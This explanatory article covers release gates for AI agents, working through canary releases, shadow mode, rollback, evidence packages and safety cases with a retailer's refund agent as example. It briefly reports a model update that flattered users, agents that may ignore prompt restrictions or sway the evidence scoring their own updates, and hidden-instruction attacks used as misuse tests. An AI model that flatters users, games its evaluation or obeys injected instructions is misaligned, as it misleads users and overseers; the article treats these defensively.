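# Release gates for AI agents: evidence, certificates, canary releases, rollback and sign-off

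## What is released, and what a release gate decides

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools such as a database query or a payment service, and uses the results to choose the next step. A release gate is the point where someone decides whether a new or changed agent may do real work. The new version passes only if stated conditions hold; otherwise the old one stays in service. Tuan and Sanyal point out in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) that avionics, medical devices and cars have long had standards that require structured checks before use, and they find no equivalent yet for the agents that companies run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also finds fewer established technical practices for testing and deploying agents than for other stages of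 their life cycle, and calls for clear criteria for release, update and retraction.

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service agent that handles 40,000 conversations a day. The agent can read orders, send email and issue refunds of up to 200 euros. It issues a wrong refund in 0.4% of conversations, or 160 times a day, which could cost the retailer up to 32,000 euros a day. The retailer has built a new version and wants to know whether to switch to it.

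### The six parts of an agent configuration

The retailer is replacing an agent configuration, which includes more than a model. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) describes an agent as a list of six components, which together make up this configuration. A change to any of them can change what the agent does.

| Part | In the retailer's agent | A change that makes a new version |
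|---|---|---|
| Model version | A language model that a provider hosts | The provider retires the model and the retailer moves to its successor |
| Prompts | Standing instructions, including the refund policy | One added sentence that asks for shorter answers |
| Memory | Notes on earlier conversations with each customer | A new rule for which notes the agent retrieves |
| Tools | Order lookup, refund service, email | The refund service starts to expect amounts in cents |
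| Orchestration code | The program that calls the model and passes tool results back to it | A routine that deletes old context to save time |
| Permissions | The 200-euro cap, the right to send email | A cap of 500 euros |

Lonkar's sixth component, which he calls governance constraints, covers more than permissions. It includes data-access restrictions, resource ceilings and requirements for human approval. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, divides a deployment into model, data, action space, human oversight, shutdown mechanisms and intended use. Intended use is an important addition to Lonkar's list. If the retailer moved the same agent, unchanged, from refunds to insurance claims, it could learn little from the old tests about how the agent would do the new job. A release decision therefore has to specify both the configuration and the use.

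It may seem excessive to call one added sentence a release. Claude Code, the coding agent of Anthropic, is a good reason to do so. Its users complained for about two months in the spring of 2026 that results had got worse, and the company eventually traced the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. According to The Decoder, internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks and much shorter waits. Users found the product less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.
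- On 26 March it shipped code to clear the model's older reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the clearing at every later turn, so that Claude seemed "forgetful and repetitive", in the words of the company's report that Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, picked out.
- On 16 April it added a prompt instruction to reduce verbosity. In combination with other prompt changes the instruction hurt coding quality, and the company withdrew it on 20 April.

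The faults lay in a setting, a piece of orchestration code and a line of text. As Willison notes, the models were not to blame. Most of this is the company's own account, but InfoQ (2026) also describes an independent audit of 6,852 session files by Stella Laurenzo, who found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. The company's report does not confirm all of her claims. The company has since promised broader tests for every change to the system prompt, along with gradual rollouts, which means treating even a one-line prompt change as a release. Ordinary online services have a similar history. Google's *Canarying Releases* attributes most of Google's own incidents to pushes of new program versions or new configuration.

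The model is the hardest part for an operator to keep fixed, because its provider can change it. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the name `chat-latest` points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI updated it on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026. An agent built on that name received three model updates in ten weeks without any action by its operator. Operators can avoid most of this problem, but perhaps not all of it, by following OpenAI's advice to use other models in production. On 13 March OpenAI changed the image encoder of GPT-5.4 to fix a small bug, and told customers that they didn't need to do anything. The fix was probably an improvement, but if the retailer's agent used GPT-5.4 to judge refund claims from photographs of damaged goods, its test results from 12 March would be for a slightly different agent from the one running after the fix.

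Providers also retire models. OpenAI gives notice so that customers can test a replacement, but the operator does not choose the deadline for releasing it. The operator can run its gate before an announced change takes effect. If the change has already happened, it can only repeat its tests and decide whether the agent may stay in service.

*Loop Engineering* (2026), a study of coding agents in production, describes a system that treats old evidence as invalid when a part changes. In one episode, a review produced a new version of the code after the system had recorded test evidence for the previous version. The mismatch invalidated both the old evidence and the old approval, and the rule made no exception for versions that were nearly the same. This one episode shows that the rule can work, but not how often it would catch stale evidence elsewhere.

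Such a rule creates a lot of work if every change has to pass the heaviest gate. Lonkar suggests sorting changes into risk tiers before testing, with wording changes at the bottom and changes to financial permissions at the top. That seems sensible, but the Claude Code instruction about verbosity would probably have been put in the bottom tier. Even a light gate for small changes therefore needs some test of what the agent does after the change.

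### Three decisions that share the word "release"

A laboratory releases a model when it makes the model available to customers or users, as OpenAI did with the GPT-5.6 family on 9 July 2026. The laboratory can test the model broadly, but it does not know that a retailer will connect the model to a refund service. It can also release a changed model under an old name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update of 25 April 2025 that made the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT flatter users more and made it more likely to endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

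An organisation releases an agent when it puts a whole configuration to work in a particular job. In this case the retailer makes that decision. The laboratory's tests are useful background but can't settle it, because five of the six parts belong to the retailer. Liability doesn't necessarily stay with the technology's supplier either. Tuan and Sanyal describe a Vietnamese bank that tried an agent for screening customers against a sanctions list. Under Vietnamese law, the bank, not the vendor, is liable for a missed match.

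An agent can also adopt its own update. Some agents rewrite their prompts, memories or workflows based on past interactions, and a rewrite that persists is a release even if no engineer made it. The agent proposing the change may also affect the evidence for it, for example by changing how it formats the answers that are scored. Lonkar would let the agent propose any update but keep it out of the audit, and would require each update to pass a statistical test on fresh data before it becomes permanent.

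### The working vocabulary

The candidate is the configuration that someone proposes to release, and the incumbent is the one now in use. Lonkar separates three outcomes at the gate: the candidate passes, it fails, or there is too little evidence to tell. The incumbent stays in the last two cases, but Lonkar wants the operator to log them separately, because a team that knows its candidate is bad has different work to do from a team that needs more data.

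The evidence package consists of the tests, records, arguments and plans used to make the release decision. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, includes risk decisions, version records, tests of controls, approvals and observed actions. It also separates an agent's account of an action from the authoritative record of what was executed. For the retailer, the agent's message reporting a 40-euro refund is weaker evidence than the entry in the payment system. A complete package also needs more than a good test score. In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026), the behavioural score is one input to the decision, and a failed mandatory control can block release however high the score is.

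An evidence certificate, as a working definition, is a signed record that states which configuration someone assessed, on what evidence, with what verdict, for what use and until when. The term has no standard meaning, and authors use "certificate" for quite different objects:

- a test verdict: Tuan and Sanyal issue a Trust Certificate for an agent version, with the verdict Approved, Conditional or Rejected, while in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) the certificate covers one completed run
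- a signed admission record, which in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) a broker program checks before it executes a proposed action
- a mathematical proof that a single action satisfies stated constraints, as in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026)
- a legal declaration: Saparning proposes a machine-readable licence to operate, with an expiry date and a way to revoke it.

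So readers learn very little from the claim that an agent has a certificate unless they know whether the certificate covers a version, a run, an action or a deployment.

Shadow mode means running the candidate on real inputs without letting its actions take effect. When the Vietnamese bank ran its screening agent this way, the agent handled 27 customer cases correctly but missed two matches against a United Nations sanctions list. A simulation gate then flagged the cause, a rule that dropped the diacritics from Vietnamese names.

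A canary release lets the candidate act, but only on a small, bounded share of real work, while the operator compares it with the incumbent. In Google's definition, the change goes to only part of a service and for a limited time, and an evaluation of the results belongs to the process. (Security testers and benchmark authors also use "canary" for a marker string that reveals leaked text, which is a separate matter.)

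Rollback means restoring the incumbent configuration after the candidate has failed. It does not recover money the candidate has paid out or unsend its emails. The operator needs to offset those effects with a new action, called a compensating action, such as reclaiming a wrong refund.

Sign-off is a named person's recorded decision to allow the release. That person must have the authority to refuse; otherwise, the signature shows only that they were informed.

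### Why agents are harder to release than ordinary software

Most of this vocabulary comes from ordinary software, where a tester can usually repeat a failure by repeating the input. But *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that an agent can take a different path on each run. A single success therefore proves little. In the retailer's case, if conversations are independent, a test of 100 conversations with the incumbent would find no wrong refunds about 67% of the time. A candidate that made wrong refunds twice as often would still show none about 45% of the time.

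Agents also act on the world. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, stress that a minor error early in a sequence of steps can grow into a high-impact action. Malicious instructions hidden in an input might make a chatbot produce misleading text, but they can make an agent with tools run code or send out private data. In the retailer's case, an agent that misreads an order number could refund the wrong order and email the customer to confirm it, and the customer could spend the money before the retailer notices the mistake.

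An agent with memory can change while it is being tested. Lonkar would forbid a candidate to change itself during a canary, because the operator would then no longer be watching the version that passed the audit. The retailer's agent writes notes about customers as part of its job, so the retailer cannot freeze everything. It could freeze the rules for writing and retrieving notes and let the notes accumulate, though a bad enough set of notes might still change the agent's behaviour. Tasks in progress also complicate a release. Ge and colleagues recount how the team behind Claude Research, a system of agents that search in parallel, had to avoid updating agents midway through long tasks, so it ran the old and new versions side by side and shifted traffic gradually.

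Finally, an evaluator has to score the agent, and it may be a program, a person or another language model. A web server reports its own errors, so a program can count them, but whether a refund was right may depend on the policy, the order history and what the customer wrote. Lonkar warns that an update can change the style of an agent's answers, and with it how closely the evaluator agrees with a more careful assessment. A candidate that explained its refunds more fluently might then score better than the incumbent while making just as many mistakes.

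People who work on release gates disagree about what a release decision should mainly depend on. Some favour a canary release, which limits live use at first, because certain faults appear only in real work. Others want proof before any real use, certificates that a machine can check, or a named person who answers for the release. Few would rely on one of these alone, but they disagree about how much a canary can detect, how much rollback can undo, whether anyone can trust and audit evidence that software generates, and whether sign-off changes what an organisation releases.

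## The case for testing on a small share of real work

The argument for canary releases comes from companies that run large online services and practise continuous delivery, which means releasing software in small, frequent and largely automated steps. They believe that no test environment fully reproduces production, the live service with its real users and data. Google wants tests to give reasonable confidence in a release but still expects some defects to get through, because tests miss some situations and test machines differ from live ones. Installing a new version everywhere at once spreads those defects across the whole service.

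Continuous delivery tries to limit the harm from faulty releases. Teams release often, so each release contains few changes, and they have less to search through and undo when something breaks. They also send only a small share of traffic to a new version at first. In Google's example, a faulty version fails on 20% of requests. If that version serves 5% of the traffic, the whole service fails on only 1% of requests until the team withdraws it. Even if the team takes just as long to notice the fault, users suffer a twentieth of the damage that a full release would cause. Google calls this a very simple model. It assumes an even load and leaves out incidents such as data leaks, where a single case can do most of the harm.

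Some researchers go further, arguing that only live use can show whether agents improve anything. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) grades the evidence for 22 systems that use language models to diagnose or repair online services. In its grading, a benchmark shows relative accuracy, a replay of old incidents has the benefit of hindsight, and a shadow deployment shows that people use the system. Only a canary planned in advance, or a similar comparison in production, can establish an outcome. Just two of the 22 systems could change a live service, and neither had such evidence. The evidence for canaries therefore comes mostly from ordinary software.

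### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is a strong case for staged release. CrowdStrike makes security software, called a sensor, that runs on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, it sent a configuration update to its Windows customers without staging the release, and computers that received it crashed. The company withdrew the update 78 minutes later. By then it had hit 8.5 million devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*, and airlines, banks and healthcare were among the sectors disrupted. Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but the others took longer to recover. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of sensors were back online on 29 July, ten days later.

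The sensor, the program on the customer's computer, compares events with patterns that CrowdStrike sends as data. In February 2024 the company introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first live patterns all had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. One of the two patterns sent on 19 July had a specific criterion in that field. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, ran past the end of the list and crashed Windows. A validation program had passed the new pattern because it was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values.

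CrowdStrike already released its sensor code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Patterns did not go through these stages. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company relied on a March stress test, the validation program and the success of four earlier patterns, all of which was evidence about other patterns. An operator who tests new agent code carefully but sends out prompt changes at once, because they are "only text", makes much the same distinction.

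If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to one device in a hundred, the same fault would have crashed roughly 85,000 devices instead of 8.5 million. The fault would also have appeared quickly, because devices crashed the next time Windows reported an event of the relevant kind. The company has since introduced a canary stage followed by releases to successively larger groups of devices, with a waiting period after each expansion.

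But five of the six findings in CrowdStrike's analysis concern missing or faulty checks, and only one concerns staging. A single test with a specific value in the last field could have exposed the fault before any customer's computer crashed. Four months of live use had not exposed it, because no live pattern had used that field. A crash is also about the easiest fault for a canary to detect, whereas a wrong refund sets off no alarm and the customer who receives it may not complain.

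### From shadow mode to full release

An operator can begin with shadow mode. In one form, which Google calls traffic teeing, the live version answers the user while the candidate receives a copy of the request. The operator can compare the two answers before discarding the candidate's. Google considers the copied traffic representative, but finds teeing harder to set up than a simple canary and less reliable when the two versions share stored data.

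The retailer's refund agent would run into that problem immediately. If the incumbent has just refunded an order, the candidate will look up the same order, find it already refunded and perhaps refuse a refund that it would otherwise have made. The retailer would have to show the candidate the order as it stood before the refund. Conversations are harder still to replay, because the customer's second message replies to what the incumbent wrote. Shadow mode can show what the candidate would do next at many points in real conversations, but not how a conversation would have gone if the candidate had handled it from the start.

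In the canary, the candidate acts for a small group. The operator should assign users or sessions to that group, not single requests. Google describes a client whose first request goes to the canary and whose second goes to the control group, which the incumbent still serves. The canary's answer may change the second request, and so change how the control behaves. An agent's memory makes this problem worse. If the candidate wrongly notes that a customer is entitled to a goodwill refund, the incumbent may read the note the next day and pay the refund. The retailer should therefore assign by customer, keep each customer in the same group and keep the two groups' notes apart. Lonkar adds that several cases from one user's session are not statistically independent, so an operator who counts them as independent will be too sure of the result.

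The control has to run at the same time as the candidate. A team that compares this week with last week can't easily tell a bad release from a busy weekend. In 2018 Google and Netflix published Kayenta, a program that compares canaries automatically. In *Introducing Kayenta*, Kaul and Phillips recommend using a fresh copy of the incumbent as the control, because a program that has just started can behave differently from one that has been running for weeks. The team starts the candidate and the copy together, typically three instances of each, and leaves the rest of production alone. The example in the *Kayenta* documentation for Argo Rollouts, an open-source release tool, runs both for an hour before Kayenta compares them.

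For an agent, the fresh copy used as the control should also have the same limits and kind of memory as the candidate. If the candidate may refund only 50 euros and the control may refund 200, a difference in refund totals is weak evidence about the candidate. Even with a good control, the comparison misses a fault that affects both groups, such as one caused by a provider changing the model behind both versions. Google therefore advises operators to keep absolute limits alongside the comparison.

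The operator chooses the metrics and thresholds before the canary starts. Otherwise a team that wants to release can look at the results and pick a metric on which its candidate did well. Google suggests using perhaps no more than a dozen metrics, because each one needs its own definition of acceptable behaviour. Thresholds that are too strict produce false alarms, and engineers start to ignore the canary or switch it off. The measuring period also matters, because a 30-minute canary judged on errors per hour can fail because of errors that happened before it began.

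A stage should last at least as long as one piece of work takes to finish. If some refund cases wait three days for a photograph of the damaged goods, a two-day stage will end before those cases are resolved. Google starts with a small stage, where it checks for obvious signs of trouble such as crashes and failed requests, and leaves subtler measures for larger stages. At the end of each stage, the operator, or a program following the rules set earlier, promotes the candidate or aborts.

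The abort has to work even when the canary program itself crashes. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), a design for releasing updates to robots and other embodied agents, describes a simple program that marks a crashed canary job as failed but leaves the provisional version active. The design instead restores the earlier version before passing on the error, and records the rollback in the audit log.

### How automated canary analysis compares the groups

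*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes an internal service that Google used for this comparison before Kayenta appeared. A separate release tool installs the change on part of a service and requests a verdict. The analysis service then fetches measurements for the canary and the control, such as crash rates, and applies a statistical test to each pair. If any check fails, the whole canary fails. The release tool receives a pass or fail without a confidence score, because Google did not want each tool to have its own rules for interpreting one. The analysis service needs at least five minutes of data. It evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day.

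Davidovič and Beyer believe the service probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, though this is the company's own estimate. The team considered ignoring some failed canaries at random to measure the benefit, but expected no clear answer because many other things affect how bad an outage becomes. Google Cloud also reports an estimate by Waze, the navigation company, that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Both estimates are plausible, but neither comes from a controlled comparison.

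Kayenta produces a score instead. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, the documentation of the release software into which Google and Netflix built it, sets out the default method, which comes from Netflix:

1. The program checks whether it has data for each metric from both groups, and can remove extreme values.
2. It compares the two sets of values with a Mann-Whitney U test, which asks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in the other and does not assume a bell curve. To count as a difference, the whole 98% confidence interval must lie further from zero than a quarter of the estimated difference.
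3. It checks whether the difference is larger than the operator allows and in the harmful direction. If so, the metric fails.
4. It calculates the percentage of metrics that passed in each group of metrics, and takes a weighted average to get a score from 0 to 100. A serious failure on a metric marked as critical sets the score to 0.

The operator sets two thresholds. In Kaul and Phillips' description, a score above the upper one promotes the candidate, a score below the lower one triggers a rollback, and a score in between can go to a person for approval.

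This method passes a metric unless the data show a clear deterioration, so noisy measurements make a candidate more likely to pass. In one of Spinnaker's worked examples, the canary is 23% slower than the control and still passes because the measurements vary too much, although the operator allowed only 20%. Lonkar's test before the canary, by contrast, fails the candidate unless the data show that any loss stays within a set limit. The two rules will often agree when there is plenty of data, but when there is little, the first passes most candidates and the second fails most of them.

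Missing data can be just as misleading. By default, Spinnaker leaves a metric without data out of the score, and the canary fails automatically only if at least half of all metrics are missing. Suppose that the retailer's staff take two days to decide which refunds were wrong, but the program scores the candidate after one. The most important metric is then left out, and the candidate may pass because it answered quickly. The result is even worse if the retailer has set the program to treat missing error counts as zero, because a broken review system will then make the agent look perfect. The retailer can avoid both problems by turning off the replacement with zeros, making the metric mandatory and waiting for the reviews.

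People can also defeat the analysis. Davidovič and Beyer report that some engineers at Google ignored a failed canary and released a broken version. Google's service used past results to determine which differences were normal, so an engineer could eventually retry a dangerous change so many times that the service stopped flagging it.

### What changes when the canary is an agent

Current guidance for agents keeps this procedure and adds tests of behaviour. *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends blocking a release before production if it misses thresholds for completed tasks, invented facts or choice of tools. It suggests setting the thresholds at the present version's level and tightening them as the agent builds up a record. Live traffic then moves gradually to the new version, and a quality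 alarm triggers an automatic return to the old one. AWS also recommends triggering a rollback on purpose, since a team that has never tried the procedure may first discover during an incident that it doesn't work. AWS sells tools for this work, but its advice to practise rollback applies to any supplier's tools.

The 2026 survey by Qi and colleagues recommends looking at how an agent reached a result as well as at the result, for example by counting the constraints it broke on the way. If the refund agent opens three strangers' orders before it finds the right one and pays the correct refund, the case counts as a success when only correct refunds are counted, so the canary should also record the privacy breach.

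An operator can also restrict an agent in ways that would make little sense for a web page. Lonkar lists limits on the share of requests, the users or client organisations exposed, the classes of tools, the number of tool calls, the kinds of data, the running time and the total budget. A limit on traffic alone may not be enough. One per cent of the retailer's 40,000 daily conversations is 400. If a badly broken candidate paid out the full 200 euros in each, it would cost the retailer 80,000 euros a day, more than twice the maximum cost of the incumbent's mistakes across all 40,000. Cutting the cap on each payment to 50 euros reduces the worst case to 20,000 euros a day, provided that the agent can pay only once per conversation. A total budget of 2,000 euros a day limits the loss to that amount, whatever goes wrong inside the agent.

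The refund service has to enforce these limits, because a prompt that asks the agent to spend no more than 2,000 euros is part of what the retailer is testing. But a candidate that can't pay more than 50 euros provides no evidence about how it handles a claim for 150, so the operator has to relax the limits in later stages and keep watching the candidate as it does.

For some agents, even a tightly limited canary is too risky at first. Lonkar considers splitting traffic sufficient for an agent that only reads and summarises, but prefers shadow mode or approval of each action for one that changes records or triggers outside processes. The refund agent is of the second kind.

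### What must stay fixed, and what to record

Lonkar's rule that a candidate must not change itself during a canary should cover changes by engineers too. Suppose that on the fourth day an engineer sees the agent misread a discount code and adds a sentence to the prompt. The results from before and after the change now come from different versions, so the combined figures don't measure either one. Lonkar would treat the corrected version as a new candidate unless the operator has separately justified a method for learning during use. The control should also stay unchanged, because if someone improves the incumbent halfway through, the candidate will seem to have got worse.

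This rule is hardest to keep when the correction is obviously right. The retailer can still make the correction, but it then has to abort the canary, put the new version through the gate and start the canary again. Small releases make this easier because there is less to retest.

The record of the canary allows someone else to check later what ran and why it stopped. Lonkar would include:

- a hash of the candidate and one of the incumbent, a hash being a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the contents and that changes if anything in them changes
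- the start and end times, and how much work the candidate handled
- the values of the metrics, and any alerts
- the reason for a rollback, and any compensating actions.

The retailer's hash has to cover the prompts, tool definitions, permissions and memory rules as well as the code. If a provider hosts the model, the retailer can't hash it and has to record the most exact version name the provider offers. The retailer should also take the hash from the running system. In the three test releases that *Loop Engineering* followed to completion, the release program checked the running system rather than accepting a successful deployment request as proof. Without that check, a retailer could spend a week monitoring the incumbent while believing it was the candidate.

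### A canary plan for the refund agent

The plan below is for a large change, such as a move to a new model. The numbers are illustrative, and a real retailer would set them from its own refund history. In each live stage, a fresh copy of the current agent serves an equal-sized group of customers under the same limits.

| Stage | Limits | Metrics | Abort conditions | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
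| Shadow mode, 7 days | Copies of 2,000 conversations a day; the refund and email tools only record what the agent tries to do | Wrong refunds proposed; justified refunds refused; tool errors | An attempt to refund more than 200 euros or to open another customer's order | Engineer on duty |
| Approval of each action, 3 days | 1% of customers, about 400 conversations a day; an employee approves every refund and email | Proposals that the employee rejects; time per case | As above, or more than 10% of a day's proposals rejected | Engineer on duty; the approving employee |
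| First live stage, 7 days | 1% of customers; one refund of up to 50 euros per conversation; 2,000 euros a day in total; 15 tool calls per conversation | Tool errors; cases handed to staff; conversations reopened; total refunded | Another customer's order opened; an email to the wrong person; an order refunded twice; daily refunds more than double the control's | Engineer on duty; refunds manager |
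| Second live stage, 7 days | 5% of customers, about 2,000 conversations a day; refunds of up to 100 euros; 15,000 euros a day in total | As above, plus wrong refunds and justified refunds refused, as judged by staff | As above, or more than 20 wrong refunds in a day | Engineer on duty; refunds manager |
| Third live stage, 7 days | 25% of customers, about 10,000 conversations a day; the normal cap of 200 euros; 100,000 euros a day in total | All of the above | As above, or more than 70 wrong refunds in a day | Engineer on duty; refunds manager |
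| Full release | All customers; the incumbent stays ready for 30 days | All of the above, against fixed limits | As above, or more than 220 wrong refunds in a day | Engineer on duty; refunds manager |

The plan counts justified refunds that the agent refused, because an agent that refused every request would never pay a wrong refund. The refund service sends claims to an employee if they are larger than the stage allows or if the candidate has reached its daily budget. Those customers wait longer but still get an answer.

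The first live stage is meant to catch only crude failures. At the incumbent's error rate, 400 conversations a day produce one or two wrong refunds, too few to compare the versions. The later limits are 20, 70 and 220 wrong refunds, while the incumbent would produce about 8, 40 and 160 in the same number of conversations. These limits are emergency stops that a program can check all day, and a candidate could stay below them and still be worse than the incumbent. Before promoting the candidate, the retailer also needs to compare it with the control, using a sample size and analysis date fixed in advance.

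Anyone in the last column may stop the release alone, without proving that the candidate caused the problem. Lonkar asks for explicit authority to stop as well as a stop condition, and the retailer needs both when the engineer on duty overnight sees a problem the table doesn't cover.

The stages before full release take 31 days, far from the daily deployment that AWS presents as a goal. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, so other changes to the agent would have to wait a month. They would then probably go out together in one large release, which continuous delivery is meant to avoid. The retailer can shorten the plan for small changes by using Lonkar's proposed risk tiers, as long as it assigns the tier before seeing any results. For a new sentence in the prompt, it might skip the approval stage and spend two days on each of the others, but it would then rely more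 on the tests it ran beforehand.

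## The case for proof before any real use

A canary release tests a candidate on people who did not ask to take part. Tuan and Sanyal propose that the operator check an agent against its operational, legal and safety limits before it handles any real case. The argument for this is strongest where one failure can cause grave or permanent harm. In such cases the operator should not test the agent on the public, so the evidence has to be sufficient before any real use.

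Suppose that once in 10,000 conversations, the retailer's new agent gives a customer's home address to a violent former partner who is impersonating her. The first live stage of the canary plan covers about 2,800 conversations, so there is a 76% chance that the fault never appears in that stage. The retailer may then promote the new agent, and after full release the fault would occur about four times a day. If the fault does appear during the canary, a customer has already been harmed. A small canary reduces the chance of this harm but not its severity, and restoring the old agent cannot undo the disclosure.

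Tuan and Sanyal also doubt the usual safeguards for deployed agents. They argue that monitoring prompts action only after harm has occurred, that people who approve each action become a bottleneck and may lack the expertise to judge it, and that an agent may ignore restrictions in its prompt. These objections are fair, but they don't establish that testing before deployment would work better, which depends on how good the tests are.

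In this argument, "proof" rarely means mathematical proof. Tuan and Sanyal rank five kinds of check by rigour, from simulation, which gives statistical confidence, to theorem proving. They accept that the most rigorous kinds may require too much computation for agents with many possible states, and their own experiment uses simulation. People who want proof before any real use can realistically ask for evidence that would convince a sceptical reader.

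### What the evidence package should contain

There is no agreed standard for what this package should contain. The list below combines what Lonkar, Tuan and Sanyal, and safety engineers in other industries ask for.

| Contents | Question | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact configuration and intended use | What would go into service, and for which job? | Hashes of prompts, code, tools and permissions; the model's version name; refunds on online orders only |
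| Hazards and their severity | What could go wrong, and how bad would it be? | A wrong refund of 40 euros: minor. A home address given to a stranger: severe |
| Capability tests | Can the agent do the job? | Ordinary and awkward claims for which staff have settled the right answer |
| Misuse tests | What happens when someone tries to exploit it? | Customers who impersonate others; instructions hidden in an uploaded document |
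| Tool-use tests | Does it use its tools correctly, even when they fail? | The refund service pays, but its confirmation never arrives |
| Evaluator and its measured error | How often is the scoring wrong, and in whose favour? | The scoring program's verdicts beside those of trained staff |
| Comparison with the incumbent | What has improved, and what has got worse? | Both versions on the same claims |
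| Known failures and waivers | Which faults does the retailer accept, and until when? | The agent misreads handwritten receipts; staff handle those until 31 January |
| Monitoring, canary and rollback plans | How will staff notice a wrong decision and limit the damage? | The staged plan, with the results of a practice rollback |
| Owners | Who answers for each test and each remaining risk? | Refunds manager, privacy officer, lead engineer |

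The hazards come first because they determine what to test. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, and reduce its likelihood or severity only if they can't. The retailer's agent could email the wrong person because it fills in the address itself. If the email tool always uses the address in the customer's account, the agent can no longer make that mistake, and the retailer has one less thing to test.

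Tuan and Sanyal derive their tests from written rules. Each rule produces at least two scenarios, one in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect a violation. A rule with a numerical limit also produces cases on either side of it, so the 200-euro cap calls for claims of 199 and 201 euros. Their misuse tests include attempts to override the agent's instructions, extract data, talk the agent out of a compliance check or get it to act outside its role. The tool-use tests should include tool failures. For example, if the refund service pays but its confirmation gets lost, an agent that tries again will pay twice.

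Every score depends on the evaluator. A result of 97% correct refunds means little if the scoring program accepts one bad refund in five, and it is misleading in a comparison if the program makes this mistake mainly with the candidate. The package therefore has to report how often the evaluator disagrees with a more careful procedure. If that procedure relies on human judges, Lonkar also asks how often they disagree with one another.

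A waiver is a recorded decision to release despite a known failure. It needs an expiry date because a temporary exception can become permanent. For example, the employee who handled the handwritten receipts might move to another job, leaving nobody who remembers why the agent should not see them. A waiver also needs an owner. Feakins and colleagues describe a practice in which the owner of a remaining risk decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. British safety regulation uses the standard "as low as reasonably practicable", under which an owner may stop when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

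A package meant to prove safety before release can also contain a canary plan, because even someone who demands strong evidence may want protection in case that evidence is wrong. Lonkar puts a canary after his statistical test for this reason.

### How a safety case connects the evidence

A safety case is meant to explain why the ten items should be enough, which may not be clear from reading them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. Industries such as nuclear power, aviation and rail already use safety cases. The developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and a manager, board or regulator decides. All of them start by assuming that the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise.

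A safety case has a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope includes the changes that would require a new case. An objective describes an outcome, such as a risk below a certain level, because a developer can follow every procedure and still build something dangerous. The objective can also be a comparison: makers of self-driving cars commonly argue that their car is at least as safe as a human driver. For the refund agent, a short version might begin with the claim that the candidate is safe enough to handle refunds on online orders until 31 March, and support it with three narrower claims:

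- The agent cannot pay more than 200 euros in one refund, because the refund service rejects larger amounts. Evidence: 500 requests above the cap, sent directly to the service.
- The agent makes wrong refunds no more often than the incumbent, apart from a small margin set in advance. Evidence: the comparison of the two versions, and the evaluator's measured error.
- Staff would notice a serious fault within an hour and restore the incumbent. Evidence: two rehearsals, one of them at night.

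Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to check whether the evidence supports each narrower claim and whether these claims together imply the main one. Here the argument would fail even if the evidence were excellent, because all three claims could be true of an agent that gives home addresses to strangers. A reviewer could easily miss that gap in a long list of good test results.

The claim about the refund cap is an inability argument, Buhl and colleagues' term for an argument that the system cannot cause the harm even if it tries. They consider such arguments relatively well established. Arguments that safeguards will control a dangerous system, or that the system will reliably refrain from harm, have much less science behind them. The retailer can make an inability argument more easily than a laboratory can, because its agent has one job and the retailer can remove abilities that the job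 does not require.

There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that few empirical studies exist and that critics accuse safety cases of creating false assurance, although most practitioners consider them effective. A full safety case like those used for nuclear plants would be excessive for a refund agent, but writing down the main claim and what supports it takes perhaps a day and might reveal a missing test.

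Feakins and colleagues make a different complaint, that researchers who write safety cases for advanced AI, including Buhl and colleagues, borrow the name from safety engineering but leave out much of the method. Too often, in their view, a developer finishes a model, tests it, finds no dangerous behaviour and argues that it is safe to release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and a bird-strike test is only one step in showing this. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues would start the case when design begins and maintain it until the system goes out of service. They would also keep a log of every hazard, including what the team did about it and who accepted the remaining risk.

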